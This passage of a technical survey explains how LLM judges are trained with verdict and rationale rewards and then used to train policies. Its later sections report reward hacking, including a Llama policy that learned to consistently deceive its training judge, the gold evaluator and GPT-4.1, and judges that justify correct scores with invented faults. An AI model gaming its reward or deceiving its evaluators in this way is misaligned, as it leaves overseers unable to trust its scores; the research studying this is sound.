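An outcome-only reward gives a judge full credit for a correct score, even if it justifies that score with invented faults. Shao and colleagues identified this weakness in their proof judge.

Pairwise judges are especially prone to reaching correct verdicts through flawed reasoning because they have only two verdicts to choose from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judging with solving mathematics problems. Models rarely reached a correct answer in mathematics through invalid reasoning. When judging pairs of responses, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct verdict with a flawed critique 26% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 did so 44% of the time. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so rewarding correct verdicts filters out some bad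 reasoning, but much of it still earns the reward.

### How outcome-only training can weaken reasons

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when it checks each claim, and 79% of the time when it prefers the more polished response. Checking earns only 0.01 more reward on average, a difference that noise can easily hide. If long checks sometimes introduce mistakes, preferring polish may even earn more, and nothing in the reward would then stop the judge from abandoning the checks.

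Three groups measured what happened to the reasons during this kind of training:

- Chen and colleagues, who developed STEP-GRM, measured process consistency, which is how closely the judge's criteria match those in human explanations. For the criteria that matched, they also measured how often the judge correctly said which response did better.
- Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team measured rationale consistency, the share of human reasons that the judge also gives.
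- Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, counted right verdicts whose rationales missed the decisive reason in a reference explanation.

| Experiment | Measure | Before | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM | Verdict accuracy | 72.75% | 74.93% |
| STEP-GRM | Process consistency | 30.18 | 27.43 |
| STEP-GRM | Accuracy on single criteria | 58.62% | 54.28% |
| Qwen team | Rationale consistency, general requests | 25.1% | 21.1% |
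| Qwen team | Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| R-Align, 14B | Verdict accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| R-Align, 14B | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | 40.0% | 46.9% |
| R-Align, 8B | Verdict accuracy | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| R-Align, 8B | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | 45.8% | 44.6% |

The "before" figures for the STEP-GRM judge describe its performance after it had already learned to imitate written evaluations. Verdicts improved but reasons got worse in both STEP-GRM and the larger R-Align judge.

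The larger R-Align judge gave both the right verdict and the right reasons on 40.1% of all HelpSteer3 pairs, down from 44.5%. Lucky new verdicts therefore can't be the only reason it had more right verdicts with wrong reasons, since it had also lost some of the good reasons it used to give. The smaller judge's reasons improved slightly on HelpSteer3 and got slightly worse on two other tests.

The Qwen team also found that, before training, 17.8% of the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other. After outcome-only training, 62.0% did. The judge also more often made vague claims, such as "the code has a logical error", without saying where the error was.

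Language models graded the reasons in all three studies, and most of the declines were only a few points. But the studies used different graders and training data, and their results were still mostly in the same direction. It is fairly clear that outcome-only training can damage reasons, but it is unclear how much damage to expect in a new project.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier

Shao and colleagues added a second model to check the faults that their judge reports. They built it in four steps:

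1. They trained a first judge with only the format and score rewards.
2. Mathematical experts read the judge's analyses and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned by reinforcement learning to predict these grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the judge's analysis, lists any problems in the analysis, and gives a grade. Its own reward depends on its format and on how close its grade is to the expert's.
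4. They continued training the judge with the product of three rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The grade depends mostly on whether the faults reported in the analysis are real. If none are real, the grade is 0. If only some are, it is 0.5. If all are real, or the analysis reports none, the grade is normally 1, but it drops to 0.5 if the analysis contains inaccurate statements or gives a score that doesn't fit the faults it found.

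Take the flawed proof that $n^2 - 1$ is divisible by 8 for odd $n$, in which step 3 contains the fatal error. It deserves 0, and all four rollouts in this group give it 0:

| Faults reported | Score reward | Meta-verification grade | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false inference in step 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Only the missing case $n = 1$ in step 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.30 |
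| An invented algebra mistake in step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |
| The false inference and the missing case | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.90 |

The second rollout gets 0.5 rather than 0 because the missing case is real but minor. With the outcome-only reward, all four rollouts get 1, so the group provides no training signal. With the product, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is about 0.415, so the first rollout's advantage is (1 − 0.625)/0.415 ≈ +0.90, and the judge learns to report the real error.

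The meta-verifier doesn't penalise missed faults. An analysis that finds nothing wrong with this proof and scores it 1 would get a meta-verification grade of 1. The correct score is 0, so the score reward is 0, and so is its product with the meta-verification grade. But if a proof has two fatal errors, a judge that reports only one of them still earns the full reward.

The rules also discourage the judge from mentioning doubtful faults. Suppose it is certain of one fatal error and suspects a second, which is 60% likely to be real. Reporting only the first earns 1. Reporting both earns 1 if the second is real and 0.5 if it isn't, for an average of 0.8. Leaving out doubtful faults makes the judge's reports more trustworthy, but less complete for someone who wants to correct the whole proof.

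On held-out proofs, the average quality of the judge's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores remained as accurate as before. Since the judge was trained to get high grades from the same meta-verifier, some of the gain could come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Expert grades for a new sample of analyses would be stronger evidence.

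Kong and colleagues tested whether a similar reward also improves verdicts. Their meta-verifier's task is easier because it compares the judge's analysis with an expert's notes on the same proof. They trained one judge only on verdicts and another on the meta-verifier's grades, then tested both on 94 proofs. The second judge was more accurate on both invalid proofs (72.1% versus 67.3%) and valid proofs (66.1% versus 65.5%). With so few proofs, this is only weak evidence that rewarding reasons improves verdicts.

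### Rewarding reasons that people gave

Most preferences have no proof behind them, but people may have explained their choices. The Qwen team turned such explanations into a reward. Their judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and another model matches them one to one with the human reasons. The reward is the average precision:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k \, m_k$$

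Here $H$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match.

Suppose a person gave four reasons, and the judge lists five. If its first and third reasons match, the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. If only its fourth and fifth match, the reward is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 \approx 0.16$. The judge therefore gets a higher reward for putting the important reasons first.

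Reasons listed after the last match carry no penalty, and the team didn't limit the length of the list during training, so a judge could add guesses at the end in the hope of another match. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding only the share of human points that the judge covered tended to cause reward hacking. They chose a measure that also depends on how many of the judge's own points match the human ones.

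The Qwen team multiplied the rationale reward by the usual 1 or 0 for the verdict. They also tried the rationale reward alone, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. The table compares the product with outcome-only training:

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × rationale | 86.7% | 79.1% |
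| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × rationale | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The larger judge leads by 22 of the 350 pairs on JudgeBench, and the smaller judge leads by 32. Both judges also improved on RM-Bench, so these leads are unlikely to be due to chance.

Rationale consistency on general requests was 25% before training, 21% after outcome-only training and 37% after training with the product as the reward. On creative writing, which other people had annotated, the figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so the new reward mostly prevented a decline there. The judge may have partly learned what the annotators of its training data tend to mention.

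A later comparison was less favourable to the Qwen team's reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used it to train two base models and tested them on seven benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 65.9% accuracy, the same as with outcome-only GRPO, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 66.6%, compared with 67.4% with outcome-only GRPO. However, the reward needs human explanations, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs.

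### Reference reasons from a model

R-Align avoids the shortage of human explanations by having Gemini 3 Pro write them. For most training pairs, Gemini sees the correct label and explains it. For HelpSteer3, it combines several annotators' comments into one explanation. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then checks whether the judge's rationale contains the decisive reasons. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and its rationale passes, and 0 otherwise.

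Rewarding sound reasons as well as correct verdicts reduced the 14-billion-parameter judge's share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 from 46.9%, with outcome-only training, to 29.2%. Its verdict accuracy rose slightly, from 75.5% to 76.3%. For the smaller judge, the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons fell from 44.6% to 34.6%.

Gemini can write a convincing explanation for a wrong label, and the judge would then be rewarded for repeating it. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that the same preference can have several valid reasons. They argue that this matters little in practice, because strong models seldom fail the check. But in the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and did the checking. When it was also tested as a judge, 5.6% of its correct verdicts failed the check, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Some of that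 gap may reflect Gemini agreeing with its own explanations. References from several models, or from people, would make the argument more convincing.

### Multiplying or adding the rewards

Developers can either add or multiply the rewards for the verdict and the reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds them, but only when the verdict is correct. A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus of $\lambda$ (at most 1) if its critique is close enough to the human one.

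| Reward | Right verdict, sound reasons | Right verdict, unsound reasons | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for right verdicts | $1 + \lambda$ | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that, in a group of four rollouts, two reach the right verdict for unsound reasons and two reach the wrong verdict. With the product, all four earn 0 and the group has no effect. With the bonus, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the judge learns which response is better but also learns to repeat the unsound reasons. The product avoids rewarding unsound reasons, but it wastes more groups early in training, when sound reasons are rare.

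Neither design rewards good reasons that lead to a wrong verdict. This matters little if wrong verdicts nearly always come with flawed critiques, as the study found.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Many judges write a rubric, or list of criteria, and mark which response does better on each one before giving the overall verdict. But a judge can pick the winner first and then rate it better on every criterion. Chen and colleagues designed STEP-GRM to prevent this.

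A separate 4-billion-parameter model, called a probe, was trained to judge one criterion at a time. It receives the user's instruction, both responses and one criterion, but not the judge's other criteria or verdict, and outputs A, B or tie. The judge's criterion reward is the share of its criteria on which it agrees with the probe. The probe stays fixed during reinforcement learning so that it can't adapt to the judge's mistakes.

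Suppose a user asks for a three-day vegetarian meal plan. Response A is vegetarian but gives few details. Response B is more detailed but contains chicken. The judge correctly prefers A, then claims that A is better in every way:

| Criterion | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no meat | A | A |
| Covers all three days | A | Tie |
| Gives quantities for the ingredients | A | B |
| Suits a vegetarian household | A | A |

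The judge agrees with the probe on two of the four criteria, so its criterion reward is 0.5. The full reward weights the verdict and the criteria at 1 each and correct formatting at 0.2, so this assessment earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. A judge that reported the tie and B's advantage, but still chose A because of the meat, would earn 2.2. An outcome-only reward would give both assessments the same score.

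The probe doesn't check whether the criteria matter. A judge could raise its reward with trivial criteria, such as whether both responses are in English. STEP-GRM therefore also guides the choice of criteria with reference rubrics written by a much larger Qwen model.

The judge first writes its assessment without the reference rubric. The training program then adds the rubric to the prompt and calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each token with that help. The difference in log-probability is

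$$\Delta_t = \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{with rubric}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{without rubric})$$

Each token gets a weight of $\sigma(5\Delta_t)$. If the rubric doubles a token's probability, from 0.2 to 0.4, the weight is 0.97. If it halves the probability, the weight is 0.03. Training mainly raises the probability of tokens that the rubric makes more likely, such as words naming an important criterion. After training, the judge runs without the rubric or the probe.

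Chen and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested the judge on HelpSteer3:

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Process consistency | Accuracy on single criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75% | 30.18 | 58.62% |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 74.93% | 27.43 | 54.28% |
| With the probe, no rubric guidance | 76.15% | 28.76 | 63.37% |
| With rubric guidance, no probe | 75.56% | 32.47 | 56.45% |
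| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 35.25 | 65.75% |

Each part mainly improved its intended target. The probe alone made the judge more accurate on single criteria but left its choice of criteria further from people's than before reinforcement learning. Rubric guidance alone did the reverse. Together they did better on all three measures than either alone.

Training the probe mattered more than its size. A 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.3% on RewardBench with a trained 4-billion-parameter probe and 84.3% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter model as the probe. With a trained 8-billion-parameter probe, it scored 85.4%. Rewarding only correct verdicts gave 83.5%, so the probe's effect on overall accuracy was modest.

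The probe learned from the larger Qwen model's evaluations, which contained both criteria and a final preference. If that model tended to favour the response it preferred overall on every criterion, the probe may have learned the same bias, even though its input never includes a verdict. The HelpSteer3 results are somewhat reassuring because they rest on human comments, although another Qwen model turned those comments into reference evaluations.

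### Two ways to use human critiques

EnGRICH and position-selective self-distillation both train judges with the human comments in HelpSteer3. EnGRICH uses the comments to grade a finished assessment, while self-distillation uses them as a hint that changes which words the judge should have written.

**EnGRICH.** Li and colleagues train one model to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If $m$ points match, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, the critique's score is

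$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

The score is $6/(6 + 2 + 2) = 0.6$ when three points are matched, two are missing and one is incorrect. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a weighted bonus for $q$, while a wrong verdict earns 0.

The same labels help when every rollout in a group has reached the wrong verdict. The program gives the judge one of its failed assessments, along with the key points and their labels but not the correct verdict, and asks it to try again. If the new verdict is right, the new assessment replaces the failed one, so the judge can learn from the difference between right and wrong verdicts in the group.

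Only a fifth of the training pairs have human critiques. For the rest, the model that lists key points earns reward when its points lead to higher scores for critiques with correct verdicts than for critiques with wrong ones. The key points could then become an indirect way of rewarding the verdict. Continued training on the human critiques limits this risk.

With Li and colleagues' method, the Qwen model's average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 69.2%, up from 65.9% with outcome-only GRPO. For Gemma, it rose from 67.4% to 70.3%. Of Gemma's correct verdicts, 17.1% came with critiques that disagreed with the human ones, compared with 25.8% without the bonus for good critiques. When the researchers froze the model that lists key points, Gemma's average accuracy fell to 66.7%, slightly below outcome-only training.

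In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) train the judge without a separate checker. The judge writes an assessment, and the same model then processes it again with the human rationale added to the prompt. At each position, training moves the judge's next-token predictions towards those it makes with the rationale.

The rationale can make these predictions more or less certain. In one example, the words "correctly includes" led the judge to give "Correctness" a probability of 97% as the next criterion. In another, the judge had given "Originality" a probability of 83%, but a rationale about verifiable details spread the probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues suspected that training on positions where the rationale sharply reduces uncertainty teaches the judge to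 memorise particular words, so they skipped the 70% of positions with the largest reductions and trained on the rest.

The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The chat column comes from RM-Bench and the next four from RewardBench 2. The last column averages the overall scores on both benchmarks.

| Training | Chat | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
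| Outcome-only | 74.1% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 87.4% | 92.4% | 80.3% |
| Self-distillation, all positions | 76.7% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| Self-distillation, selected positions | 80.5% | 79.2% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 82.5% |

Self-distillation helped most on tasks such as chat, where the hard part is choosing what matters. Outcome-only training remained better at mathematics and safety in RewardBench 2. Skipping a random 70% of positions gave an average of only 79.6%, so it seems to matter which positions are skipped.

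Hong and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts but not whether its claims about the responses became more accurate, and their method doesn't check those claims. The method may teach a judge to consider factual accuracy without making it better at spotting false statements. EnGRICH checks the content of critiques, but it needs extra models during training. Both methods depend on informative human comments, and a comment such as "B is better overall" wouldn't help either one.

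### Checking the checker

All of these methods add work to training. Shao and colleagues needed experts to grade proofs and then to grade the judge's analyses of them. STEP-GRM samples 128 assessments at each training step. If each has four criteria, the probe is called 512 times per step and 256,000 times over the 500 steps. Lai and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro too expensive to use during training, and chose gpt-oss-120b because its decisions were the closest to Gemini's among the open models they tried. The finished judges need none of these additions, so judging takes about as much computation as before.

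DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier also learned from an outcome-only reward, in this case for matching the experts' grades. It can therefore give an analysis the right grade for a bad reason, just as the first judge could when scoring a proof. A third model added to check the meta-verifier would have the same problem. The checking has to end with labels that people trust, which here are the experts' grades.

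A second level can still help if checking is easier than judging, as Shao and colleagues noticed when labelling new proofs. They add that models need fewer examples to learn checking. The meta-verifier only has to check a specific claim about a specific step, whereas the judge has to search the whole proof for faults.

If a model wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, it will report at least one false fault in $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%, of proofs with 40 sound steps. A checker with the same error rate would confirm only 2% of these false reports if its mistakes were independent of the model's, but they are unlikely to be. Shao and colleagues' final judge can also do the meta-verifier's job, and a model that misunderstands a theorem may misunderstand it in both roles.

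Some faults also come with evidence that is quick to check. For example, anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 12 is a counterexample to the flawed proof's third step. Checking a claim that a proof has no faults means reading the whole proof again. This may be why the meta-verifier's rules don't ask it to look for missed errors.

The advantage is less certain outside mathematics. A counterexample can't disprove the claim that a story is dull, and a reported fault can be real but unimportant. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* includes a small test with 49 critiques of everyday responses. Without a human critique for reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound in 36 cases. When it compared the main points with a human critique, it was right in 45. GPT-5 mini improved from 24, about chance, to 42. For such tasks, a checker without a human reference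 may be too unreliable to provide the reward.

A checker can also become outdated as the judge's assessments change during training, so Wang and colleagues keep retraining the model that predicts critique quality for pairs without human comments. A fixed checker such as STEP-GRM's probe can't drift with the judge, but training has longer to exploit its weaknesses. With either kind, developers can periodically have people grade a fresh sample of rationales without seeing the checker's grades. If the checker's grades keep rising and the people's do not, the judge is learning to score well with the checker without giving better reasons.

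## Using the judge to train another model

A policy can learn from a judge through the same kind of reinforcement learning that trained the judge. The judge's verdicts first have to be converted into rewards, and there are several ways to do this.

### From verdicts to rewards

The simplest reward is a pointwise judge's score. On a whole-number scale, however, many responses to the same prompt get the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from a tie. Liu and colleagues therefore used the expected score, which averages over every score the judge might have given:

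$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the judge's probability for the score $x$. Suppose 7 is the most likely score for two responses. For the first, the probabilities are 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, so its expected score is 7.1. For the second, they are 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for an 8, so its expected score is 7.4. The second response now gets a higher reward, although both have the same most likely score.

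Expected scores help less when the judge writes a rationale first, because the rationale has usually determined the score by the time the judge outputs it. Expected scores can also magnify noise. If seven responses in a group have an expected score of 7.1 and the eighth has 7.2, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get for being the only correct answer of the eight.

Other judges check each response against a list of weighted criteria. If $z_k$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

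$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Faults have negative weights. Suppose a meal plan can gain 5 points for containing no meat, 3 for covering all three days and 2 for giving quantities, and can lose 2 for unsafe advice. A plan that meets the first two criteria but gives no quantities scores 8/10 = 0.8, or 0.6 if it also contains unsafe advice.

With a pairwise judge, a response's reward can be its win rate, the share of the other responses in its group that it beats. If the judge ranks four responses consistently, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The average is 0.5 however good the responses are, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

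Raychev and colleagues use online direct preference optimization, which avoids numerical rewards. At each step, the current policy generates two responses per prompt, and the update favours the one the judge picks.

### The cost of pairwise comparisons

A group of $G$ responses contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, which is 28 for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise judge on the same hardware, so they tried it only on a small scale.

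Pointwise judging also takes a lot of compute if the judge reasons at length. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 processors to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

To train Nemotron 3 Nano with a pairwise judge, NVIDIA arranged the 16 responses to each prompt in a circle and had the judge compare each response only with the next. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears first once and second once, which reduces the effect of position bias.

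A response's reward is its average helpfulness score over the two comparisons. If both responses in a comparison get the same helpfulness score, the judge's ranking score breaks the tie. The program adds 3.5 minus the ranking score to the first response's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. With helpfulness scores of 4 and 4 and a ranking score of 2, which favours the first response, the adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5.

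### More accurate judges and better policies

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether more accurate judgments lead to better policies. They used two off-the-shelf judges, the small Qwen2.5-3B and the more capable gpt-oss-20b, to train two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions. The judges checked the policies' answers against the criteria for each question, and a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained policies.

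Policies trained on ratings from 0 to 10 did better than policies trained on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the policies trained on ratings did better in seven of eight, even though its ratings had been less accurate than its verdicts. The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because a rating gets partial credit for being close. Most of the gains were small. The largest with gpt-oss-20b was on a test of research questions, where one policy's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589.

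Ratings may have helped by producing fewer ties. If six responses in a group of eight earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the reward can't be used to rank those six. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

Asking the judge to check all the criteria in a single call had the opposite effect. In one case, the share of groups in which every response earned the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the policy's score on held-out science questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494.

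Tied rewards don't fully explain how well a trained policy performs, though. When gpt-oss-20b judged answers to medical questions without explaining its verdicts, all responses in a group received the same reward for 38.8% of one policy's groups, compared with 6.2% when the judge explained each verdict first. The two policies still performed almost equally well.

Having the judge give its verdict before its reasons produced the best or joint best policy in 12 of 16 tests, including all eight with the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can reach a wrong verdict by relying on its own faulty critique. Reasons written after the verdict can't influence it, so this order may produce a better reward while making the reasons less useful as an account of how the judge decided.

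A judge can also improve results without further training of the policy. When a judge chose the best of 40 responses, the average score was 17.2 points higher than for a single response. But the judge saw the same criteria as the final grader, so the gain could be smaller when developers have no list of criteria.

### Judging a whole group by the same criteria

GRPO compares responses within a group, so a judge that applies different criteria to each response can give misleading rewards. Hu and colleagues designed CE-RM, a pointwise judge with 4 billion parameters, to avoid this. It writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone, then assesses every response against that list.

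Shared criteria were first tested by prompting a large Qwen model. Compared with ordinary scoring, they raised accuracy by 0.6 points on RewardBench, which has two responses per prompt, by 3.1 points on RewardBench 2, which has four, and by 3.2 points on RM-Bench, which has six.

Hu and colleagues then used CE-RM and two other judges to train Qwen3-8B for 250 steps, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows the trained models' scores on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each response with one from a fixed competitor.

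| Judge used for training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1, 32B | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| 4B judge without shared criteria | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Training with CE-RM produced a better policy than training with a judge eight times its size. With four responses per prompt, averaging four CE-RM scores for each response instead of using one raised the policy's creative-writing score from 42.9 to 48.0. Scoring eight responses once each gave a similar result with half as many judgments.

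All of these scores come from another language model, which can have weaknesses of its own.

### Why policies exploit their judges

Reward hacking can begin with ordinary errors in the judge's scores. Suppose a score is the true quality of a response plus an error, and the two are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance. Among responses that score 2 points above average, quality is on average only 1 point higher, and error accounts for the other point. Training makes these responses more likely, so the policy learns whatever caused the errors along with whatever improved the quality. Some of its new responses then exploit the same errors more effectively.

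A benchmark can miss these errors because it tests the judge on a fixed set of responses, which may include few or none of the kind a policy learns to produce after hundreds of updates.

### Liu and colleagues' experiment

To measure reward hacking, Liu and colleagues had their gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, grade the policies that their Qwen3 judges had trained.

The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to give the gold evaluator's score directly. The reasoning judges had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO. The three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen. The gold evaluator graded the policies on 1,000 other prompts.

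**Judges without reasoning.** Most of the policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge. The gold evaluator's scores rose and then fell, and by the end every policy showed severe reward hacking. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original policy, tried at four strengths, did not prevent it either.

**Reasoning judges.** Policies trained by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored high with both their own judge and the gold evaluator. The gold evaluator's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (With the smallest reasoning judge, they still declined eventually.)

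The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned to deceive the judges consistently. The gold evaluator still failed to detect the deception after the researchers repeatedly rewrote its instructions, including to add rules aimed at this behaviour.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, also learned to deceive. It scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3.

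The high scores from the gold evaluator are therefore not evidence that reasoning judges trained better policies. The researchers describe outputs only from Llama policies, so it is unclear how much the Qwen policies really improved. The Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard-V2.

### Similar agreement, different policies

The table compares several of Liu and colleagues' judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement. The last column describes how the gold evaluator scored the trained policies.

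| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Scores fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from the gold evaluator | 89.72 | Scores fell |
| 4B, imitation then GRPO | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, imitation then GRPO | 89.34 | High scores |
| 4B, GRPO only | 85.10 | Reward hacking, low scores |
| 8B, GRPO only | 85.99 | Reward hacking, low scores |

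A judge's agreement did not predict how well it worked for training another model. The judge with the highest agreement, at 89.72, led to reward hacking, while a much smaller judge at 85.94 trained policies that the gold evaluator rated highly. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite results.

The judges trained with GRPO alone also wrote out their reasoning, so reasoning by itself did not produce the high scores. The successful judges had also learned to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on versions of that reasoning averaging about 43, 200 and 980 tokens. Judges trained on the shortest version led to the most severe reward hacking, and those trained on the longest led to the highest scores.

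Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of the reasoning process can be critical. But the judges could also have picked up the gold evaluator's weaknesses by imitating it, so a policy that learned to exploit such a judge would also score well with the gold evaluator. The deceptive Llama policy fits this explanation, though the experiment doesn't show whether this happened or the judges really improved.

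### When judges without reasoning trained better policies

Raychev and colleagues at first seem to have found the opposite. They compared reasoning judges trained with GRPO to answer-only judges trained by supervised fine-tuning to give a verdict with no rationale. The experiment used pairs of stories and a gold evaluator trained on Reddit votes.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But when the judges were used to train policies, the answer-only judges' policies reached a higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight settings. The researchers calculated these ratings from the gold evaluator's pairwise verdicts. The table gives the gap between the two policies' peak ratings, which is positive when the answer-only judge's policy has the higher peak. The last column converts the gap into the chance that the gold evaluator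 would prefer a story from the answer-only judge's policy.

| Policy | Judge | Elo gap at peak | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
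| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. All eight intervals account for uncertainty from the sample of comparisons but not for variation between training runs, so they probably understate the total uncertainty.

A more accurate version of the same judge could also be a worse trainer. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate. They report only one such comparison, so chance may have affected which version did better.

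One reason is that two judges with the same number of errors can push a policy in different directions, because training on some pairs changes the probabilities of the responses more than training on others. Another is that the judge has to compare the policy's latest stories during training, while the 82.3% is its accuracy on stories that people wrote.

Reward hacking was visible within single runs. In one, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size reached a gold rating of 803 at step 320, then fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same steps, the rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. On average, policies trained with reasoning judges finished 130 Elo points below their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

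The timing of the peak depended on policy size. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, but the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. Larger judges generally helped, even when larger than the policy. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a stronger restraint on the policy didn't help. The weakest restraint tested produced the highest gold ratings.

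Training with the answer-only judges also led to repetitive story openings, which the ratings don't reflect. When the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies differ in several important ways:

| | First study (Liu and colleagues) | Second study (Raychev and colleagues) |
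|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | Reasons before scoring | Gives a verdict with no reasoning |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Policy's tasks | General requests | Stories |
| Policy training | GRPO on scores, up to 1,200 steps | Online preference optimization, about 460 steps |
| Judges whose policies the gold evaluator usually rated higher | Reasoning | Answer-only |

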